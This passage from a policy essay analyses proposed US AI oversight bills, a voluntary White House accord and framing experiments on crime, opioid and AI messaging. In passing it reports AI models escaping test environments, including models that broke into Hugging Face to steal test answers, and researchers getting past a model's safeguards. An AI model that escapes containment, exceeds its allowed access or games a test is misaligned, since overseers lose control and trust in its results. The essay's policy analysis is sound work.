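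Lieu could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, which means attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws, as testing in a controlled environment. He could argue that an environment models can leave is not controlled, so the test ended when they got out and everything they did to Hugging Face counts. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define or limit to controlled environments. OpenAI could point out that the models were still working on the test problem when they broke in. A judge would probably hesitate to call a break-in at an outside company part of a test. Even so, the wording would give a developer an excuse not to report a break-in, and reports matter most when nobody outside the company knows about it.

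The research prototype may fall outside the bill for a different reason. The bill's duties apply to companies that make a technology available to third parties, and OpenAI never offered the prototype to anyone. The answer would depend on whether the prototype counted as a separate technology from the models OpenAI sells.

There is a good reason to exclude tests. Testers often provoke a model into deceiving them to find out whether it can, and a developer that had to report each deception to Homeland Security might run fewer tests. But the drafters could have excluded only what stays inside the test environment. The breaches at Anthropic and Meta and the accident at the British AI Security Institute also happened in testing, so the exclusion may omit the most common kind of escape so far.

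The homeland security secretary would have had even more trouble finding a covered incident in the case of Fable 5. Amazon's researchers got past its safeguards, but they were testing it, and the model wrote what they asked for. It did not resist a shutdown, evade monitoring or cause $100 million in damage.

The FRONTIER Act would probably have required OpenAI to report the breach within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had lost control of a model. Loss of control counts even during a test and, unlike in California's law, even if nobody gets hurt. The bill does not define loss of control, so OpenAI might still have disputed whether the breach qualified.

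A stop order under the FRONTIER Act would have been much harder to justify. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Stealing the answers to a test falls far short of that, so the commerce secretary would have had to argue that the next escape could cause harm on that scale. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, says the government would "see a lot, but still only act on large events". The Kill Switch Act has the opposite weakness, because the secretary could act on a smaller event but only after it had happened.

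### Bills that came before the breach

The sponsors cited the breach, but it can't have inspired their bills. The draft of the Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach. Moran had introduced another bill in June, on reporting AI incidents, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, a press report on Lieu's website.

The FRONTIER Act has even older origins. Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June, according to Obernolte's *Media* page. The FRONTIER Act supplies the legislative text for one part of that broader bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework the same week as the discussion draft. So the breach created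 an opening for remedies that already existed, much as Kingdon's theory would predict.

The breach may have changed one number in the bill, the deadline for developers to report an incident, which fell from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours in the July version. But the drafters had seven weeks to make that change, and the July text is dated only one day after the breach was disclosed.

The breach clearly helped make the case for oversight. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited it as an incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors." In August another sponsor, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, sought new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). His amendment would address what went wrong more directly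 than either bill, because neither sets a standard for keeping a model inside its test environment. The elixir deaths led Congress to change what it required of drug makers in 1938, but the breach had not yet led to a comparable change for AI developers.

### Commerce or the national security apparatus

In September Trahan told a Washington audience that her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open", rather than "buried inside the national security apparatus" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

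She is partly right. The FRONTIER Act would let the public read developers' safety plans, redacted audits and final stop orders. The Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress after each order but no public report. Fidler and Kristoffersen criticised the habit of using the word "cybersecurity" to settle policy questions. Giving Commerce the job also avoids that habit, although the bill's new official would still be the under secretary "for AI Security".

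But Howard Lutnick's private letter, which took Fable 5 off the market, also came from the Commerce Department. The openness comes from the publication rules, which Congress could attach to any department. Under those rules, the secretary would not have to publish a provisional order, so a model could be offline for up to 45 days before the public learned the government's reasons.

The FRONTIER Act also relies on a new under secretary but provides very little for the office. It creates the post in one line of its definitions. The under secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, then license the verifiers, review developers' incident reports and advise on emergency orders. The commerce secretary would make the appointment without the Senate approval that other under secretaries of commerce need. The bill authorises no budget, and the only fees it provides for cover the cost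 of a register of developers. The June draft had given much of this work to the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with $100 million a year for three years and special authority to hire experts.

Homeland Security is hardly better prepared. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, which would carry out the Kill Switch Act, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. It has had no Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. Lawmakers can choose a department because it fits their framing of a risk, without checking whether it has the staff to do the work. Oregon had a similar problem when it changed its drug law before funding the clinics.

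A weak federal office matters more if it replaces state offices. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) acknowledges that the FRONTIER Act's limits on state law target frontier-safety statutes like those of California, New York and Illinois. States could still enforce generally applicable consumer protection laws and laws that protect children.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the limits would begin immediately, but the market for licensed verifiers would take years to develop. The July text also sets no end date for the limits, although Roll Call reported that they would last three years. ARI adds that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations and leaves the first decision to release a risky model with the company that profits from it. ARI supports the Kill Switch Act.

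The FRONTIER Act would restrain the federal government as well. Officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's procedure. This could be a large change, since ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the administration already regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria". If Congress passed both bills, this rule could also disable part of the Kill Switch Act. Another law could authorise such a restriction only if it expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section, and the Kill Switch Act doesn't.

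But the restraint depends on the reason an official gives for an order. A future secretary who cited foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did in June, could argue that the order was an ordinary export control and so exempt from the FRONTIER Act's hearings, deadlines and written findings.

### The voluntary accord

Congress had shown little sign of passing either bill. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on that bill since the day it was introduced and referred to two House committees. Roll Call reported a week later that no AI safety bill had a critical mass of support. Trump was calling the warnings about AI a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves. Members who wanted a law disagreed about who should run it. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, for example, wanted the Energy Department to test advanced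 models.

In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed a caucus on AI safety, with Moran as one of its three chairs. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they cited the breach. Like the AI LEAD Act, both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by early January 2027.

The White House instead chose a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general, not AI that surpasses humans. An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use the term this way, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The "super intelligence" chips in the November export rule presumably follow the same usage.

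The accord now has deadlines. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

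An administration that opposed new regulation has therefore adopted the FRONTIER Act's main everyday tool, the outside audit, but as a promise rather than a legal duty. A company that hired a friendly auditor or missed the deadline would not face the bill's fines of up to $1 million a day. The accord is quicker, though, giving the six companies about three months from signing to hire an auditor, while the FRONTIER Act would have given large developers a year after it became law.

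## Do frames cause the choice of tools? Experiments and rival explanations

In real cases, the description of a danger often changes at the same time as the laws, the interests involved and the danger itself, so it is hard to tell which of them produced a tool. In an experiment, researchers can change the description and keep the rest the same.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report about crime in Addison, a fictional city. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" its neighbourhoods. The other half read that it was a "virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" its neighbourhoods. Both versions had the same statistics, including a rise in murders from 330 to over 500 in three years. The students then wrote what Addison should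 do.

Two people sorted the answers without knowing which version each student had read. They counted more police, more jails and harsher penalties as enforcement, and work on poverty, education or root causes as reform. Among students whose answers they could classify, 74 per cent of those who read about a beast favoured enforcement, compared with 56 per cent of those who read about a virus. Most students said the statistics had influenced them, and only 15 named the metaphor.

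Thibodeau and Boroditsky had also asked 28 other people how to deal with a real beast or a real virus in a city. These people wanted to hunt the beast and cage or kill it, and to find the source of the virus and stop it spreading. The students seem to have applied the same remedies to crime.

Further experiments, with adults recruited online, tested how this works. Changing one word, from "Crime is a beast" to "Crime is a virus", produced a similar gap. But the gap disappeared when people only gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without either metaphor, so the word has to describe the crime. It also disappeared when the metaphor came in the report's last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that people interpret later facts to fit a metaphor they have already read. That would give an advantage to whoever describes a new danger first, though nobody in these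 experiments read two rival descriptions.

### Whether the effect holds up

Two years later, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) reported that the metaphor still mattered when people chose from a list of policies. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) followed up on this list-based task with four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. These added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem", and a text without supporting metaphors such as "defense systems have weakened".

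The metaphor made no detectable difference in any of the four experiments. The first three had only about 250 participants each, too few to detect a small effect reliably, but the fourth had 1,026. In the two experiments that measured preferences before and after reading, people moved towards enforcement whichever version they read. Part of that shift may come from differences between the questions, because the earlier one was about the country's ten biggest cities and the later one about a single city where crime was soaring.

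Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that Steen and colleagues had relied on an outdated classification of one of the five policies, "Develop neighborhood watch programs and do more community outreach". People had rated it slightly closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to reform in 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform and combined data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with new data of their own, 34.0 per cent of the beast group and 29.6 per cent of the virus group chose enforcement.

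They had a reason for the new classification, but under the old one the same data seemed to show that the virus metaphor made people *more* inclined towards enforcement. The result is fragile because it reverses when one answer changes category. Their other new experiment is better evidence because it left out the disputed policy and offered only a choice between more street patrols and better education.

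| Experiment | Answers counted | Enforcement, beast | Enforcement, virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, metaphor repeated in the text | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| 2011, one word | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| 2011, choosing an issue to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| 2011, same choice, metaphor at the end | 172 | 31% | 36% |
| 2014, largest follow-up, first choice under the old classification | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| 2015, patrols or education | 521 | 61% | 53% |

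In the 2015 test the metaphor made a difference of about 8 percentage points, while the gap between Republicans and Democrats was 22 points. The 2011 paper had reported that the metaphor mattered more than party. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, also found a difference in the expected direction among 115 students and graduates, but it was statistically significant only under a lenient test, and not at all when they counted mixed answers as the original study had.

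A wider review also points to a small effect. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants. They left out the 2011 crime study because it had no neutral version. On average, a metaphorical frame moved people by 0.11 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen person who had read the metaphor would lean further in its direction than one who had read a plain version about 53 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect.

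Metaphorical words alone had an effect of 0.04. Broader frames, such as covering an election as a contest of strategy, had an effect of 0.22, or about 56 per cent in the same comparison. Calling AI a defective product is closer to this broader kind, because it implies a culprit, a victim and a court. Brugman and colleagues found no significant effect on people's intentions, but only ten studies had measured them. Journal studies also tended to report larger effects than studies published elsewhere, mostly dissertations and conference papers, so the real averages may be lower.

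Framing therefore probably has a small effect, which is more likely to come from a whole account of a problem than from a single vivid word. The effect could decide a close vote, but it would rarely lead someone who supports prisons to support clinics instead.

### Describing people with opioid addiction

Many people have suggested that Americans favoured punishment for crack but treatment for opioids because news stories about opioids showed white users from outside the big cities. *How the Identity of Substance Users Shapes Public Opinion on Opioid Policy* (de Benedictis-Kessner and Hankinson, 2022) tested this explanation on 3,112 American adults. Each read a news story about a person with an opioid addiction. The person's race, sex, home (a farm, a suburb or a city centre) and the drug that started the addiction varied at random.

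Across the whole sample, the race, sex and home of the person in the story made no difference to support for spending on treatment or on arresting and prosecuting users. But readers responded somewhat differently to people of their own race. When the person in the story was Black, Black readers were 4 percentage points more supportive of treatment spending and 7 points less supportive of spending on arrests and prosecutions, while white readers were 2 points less supportive of treatment spending.

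Readers assigned 5 to 10 points less blame to people who had started with OxyContin than to people who had started with heroin, even if they had obtained the OxyContin illegally. This fits Stone's account of how causal stories assign blame.

Readers who blamed users were 17 points less likely to support treatment spending and 16 points more likely to support enforcement. But this is only a correlation. People who already dislike public spending may both blame users and oppose paying for their treatment. A single story also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

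Police chiefs have more influence over drug policy than most members of the public. *The effects of message framing on US police chiefs' support for interventions* (del Pozo, Rouhani and colleagues, 2024) reports a postal survey of 1,200 chiefs, of whom 276 replied. One question described a place where people take illicit opioids and staff revive them if they overdose. Ten per cent of chiefs agreed that it was a good way to save lives when the survey called it a "safe injection site", compared with 22 per cent when it was called an "overdose prevention site".

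That is a large relative difference, but most chiefs were unconvinced under either name, and the difference was no longer significant on the full seven-point scale of answers. Wording made little difference to support for needle exchanges, which was 18 or 19 per cent. Support for having officers give out naloxone was 74 per cent when the question mentioned overdose death and injury and 65 per cent when it mentioned "harm", a difference that could be due to chance.

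The clearest result was about the chiefs' own job. 69 per cent agreed that the police mission was to protect "public health" by reducing death, injury and risky behaviour, and 92 per cent agreed when the question said "public safety" instead. Both versions named the same outcomes, so the difference seems to lie in whether chiefs saw the problem as theirs. A frame might influence which institution takes up a problem more than it influences what that institution thinks of a particular tool.

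### Testing messages about AI

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which warnings about AI would get the public to demand regulation. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans a selection from 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk (here, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity). In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages.

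Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did very well. Weapons had modest appeal, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality and mental health did poorly, though much of the mental-health result came from one badly received message about an AI therapist. Existential risk came last overall. Trippenbach and colleagues describe it as the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in their results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

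This method makes people choose between themes, so they can't call all of them important. But one theme must come last, even if all six are persuasive. The test also had no comparison group that saw no messages, so it can't show whether any message changed people's minds. Participants didn't have to sign a petition, write to a politician, or choose between a lawsuit, a licence and a treaty.

A compelling theme might not lead to any oversight tool. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. They could identify a cause and a victim, but no one responsible other than the worker. In stories about children, people can hold the company that made the chatbot responsible. Online searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides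 linked to chatbots.

Other studies measure policy preferences but don't vary the frame. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had people in seven countries choose between packages of rules. On average they preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) compared people who see AI as a risk with people who see it as an opportunity. Among those who saw an opportunity, support for regulation depended more on their assessment of the policy's content, while views of AI as a risk seemed more closely linked to ideology and emotion. But the study didn't assign these views, so people's other beliefs may explain both their view of AI and their policy preferences.

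To test directly whether framing affects the choice of tools, researchers could randomly split people into two groups and give both the same facts about what a chatbot did. They would describe the chatbot to one group as a defective product and to the other as a weapon, then ask participants which oversight tool they wanted.

### From survey answers to oversight tools

Even a direct test would show only what members of the public tell a researcher, while officials, companies and courts choose the tools. A commerce secretary hears many descriptions of AI, often from people paid to supply them, and has firmer opinions than someone reading about Addison for the first time. Any one description should therefore be less persuasive.

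Public opinion can still influence officials, but mostly on subjects that voters care about. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research finding that elites and institutions largely determine policy when the public pays little attention. In their June 2025 survey of five countries, people ranked AI as a less serious problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. So a message could persuade most of the public without affecting which tools the government builds.

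The experiments could also underestimate the effect of frames, because a frame can matter without persuading anyone. Once Congress had written the Harrison Act as a tax, the Treasury's habits and powers influenced what happened to doctors and their patients, whatever each legislator thought about addiction. Experiments on individuals can't detect this kind of effect because they don't include agencies with staff and budgets.

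Case histories do include agencies, but they also leave room for other explanations.

### Solutions waiting for a problem

John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US federal government who worked on health and transport. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three streams that run largely independently:

- **Problems** come to officials' attention through statistics, complaints and disasters.
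- **Policies** are proposals that specialists develop and revise, often for years.
- **Politics** includes elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups.

A new policy becomes likely when problems, proposals and politics come together, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. Windows can close quickly, so people who have invested in a proposal keep it ready and attach it to whatever problem gets attention. The remedy then comes first, and its supporters describe the problem to suit it.

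To tell whether framing drove the choice of a remedy or the remedy came first, we can look at what happens when its supporters attach it to a new problem. If their understanding of the problem drove the choice, the remedy should change with the problem. If the remedy came first, its text should stay much the same and may fit the new problem badly.

The AI Kill Switch Act looks more like a case where the remedy came first. The draft existed before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and the bill may not cover that breach. But the sponsors had only two days to rewrite the bill, so a stronger test would be whether they later remove its exclusion for structured testing.

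Kingdon's theory explains less well why the two House bills differed before the breach, with one written for emergencies and the other mainly for routine supervision. Their sponsors' ideas about the danger may have influenced the drafting.

### Industry and agency interests

Alternatively, people may support the tools that benefit them and then find a description to justify those tools. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and get it designed for their benefit, for example to keep out competitors. A few companies with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of people who would each lose a little. Agencies can also gain money, staff and authority from new duties.

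A sincere description of a problem doesn't rule this out. In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, used the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists sincerely argued for these laws in public on moral grounds, while bootleggers had a reason to help keep them in place because they gained customers when the legal shops closed.

Trippenbach and colleagues expect interests to dominate American AI policy unless more of the public gets involved. They point to the power of the technology lobby and to new super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on elections. Following the cryptocurrency industry's example, these super PACs aim to elect legislators inclined not to regulate AI.

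If a tool changes while the frame stays the same, the frame can't have caused the change, but a shift in who stood to gain might have. For example, American officials treated China as a rival throughout 2026, but they changed their chip controls, relaxing the licensing policy for Nvidia's H200 in January and tightening the rules for foreign data centres in November.

Nvidia had an obvious interest in the January decision, but that proves little because nearly every rule benefits somebody. Records showing that officials changed their position soon after a company lobbied them would be much better evidence. Officials may also have had a strategic reason, such as keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips. And the November rule made some chip sales harder, so the sellers' interests don't easily explain both decisions.

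### Laws already on the books

Officials and lawyers may also describe a danger in whatever terms their existing powers require. We can test this by comparing people who respond to the same harm under different laws. Their descriptions should be similar if they form them before turning to the law, but if the law comes first, each person should describe the harm in the terms most useful under their own statute.

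The lawsuits against OpenAI come close to this comparison. Families call ChatGPT a defective product, while state attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection laws, mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public. Many of their underlying complaints are the same, including that the chatbot encourages dependence, so the laws each group can use probably explain most of the difference.

The law doesn't explain everything the states want, however, since a consumer protection statute gives no particular reason to restrict self-improving models.

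Europe's new rule that software is a product will soon take effect, which will provide another test. If European lawyers who used to describe chatbot injuries in other terms then start calling chatbots defective, the law will have changed the frame. But frames can also change laws over a longer period, because legislators had to decide that software belonged in product law before they adopted the rule.

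### Real differences between risks

The simplest rival explanation is that different dangers need different tools. A treaty won't help a teenager who is confiding in a chatbot, just as compensation can't undo the destruction of a city. The public also seems to distinguish between uses of AI. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people modestly preferred international to national rules for AI in workplaces and policing, and the preference was stronger for military AI.

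One way to test whether frames cause the choice of tools is to compare governments that face the same danger at the same time. The danger may explain what their responses have in common, but it can't easily explain why they differ.

In 2025 the British and American AI institutes dealt with many of the same frontier models, and both gave priority to testing whether models could help with hacking or with biological or chemical weapons. Those abilities would worry almost any government, so the danger alone may explain why both chose those tests. But Britain kept loss of control on its list of risks, while US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick left it off his. It is hard to see how the models themselves could explain that difference.

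This doesn't prove that the frame caused the difference. Lutnick may have left out loss of control because he thought of AI mainly as a contest with foreign rivals, or because taking that risk seriously might have meant regulating American companies. Internal drafts of his statement could help settle this, especially if an early version included loss of control and someone wrote down why it was removed.
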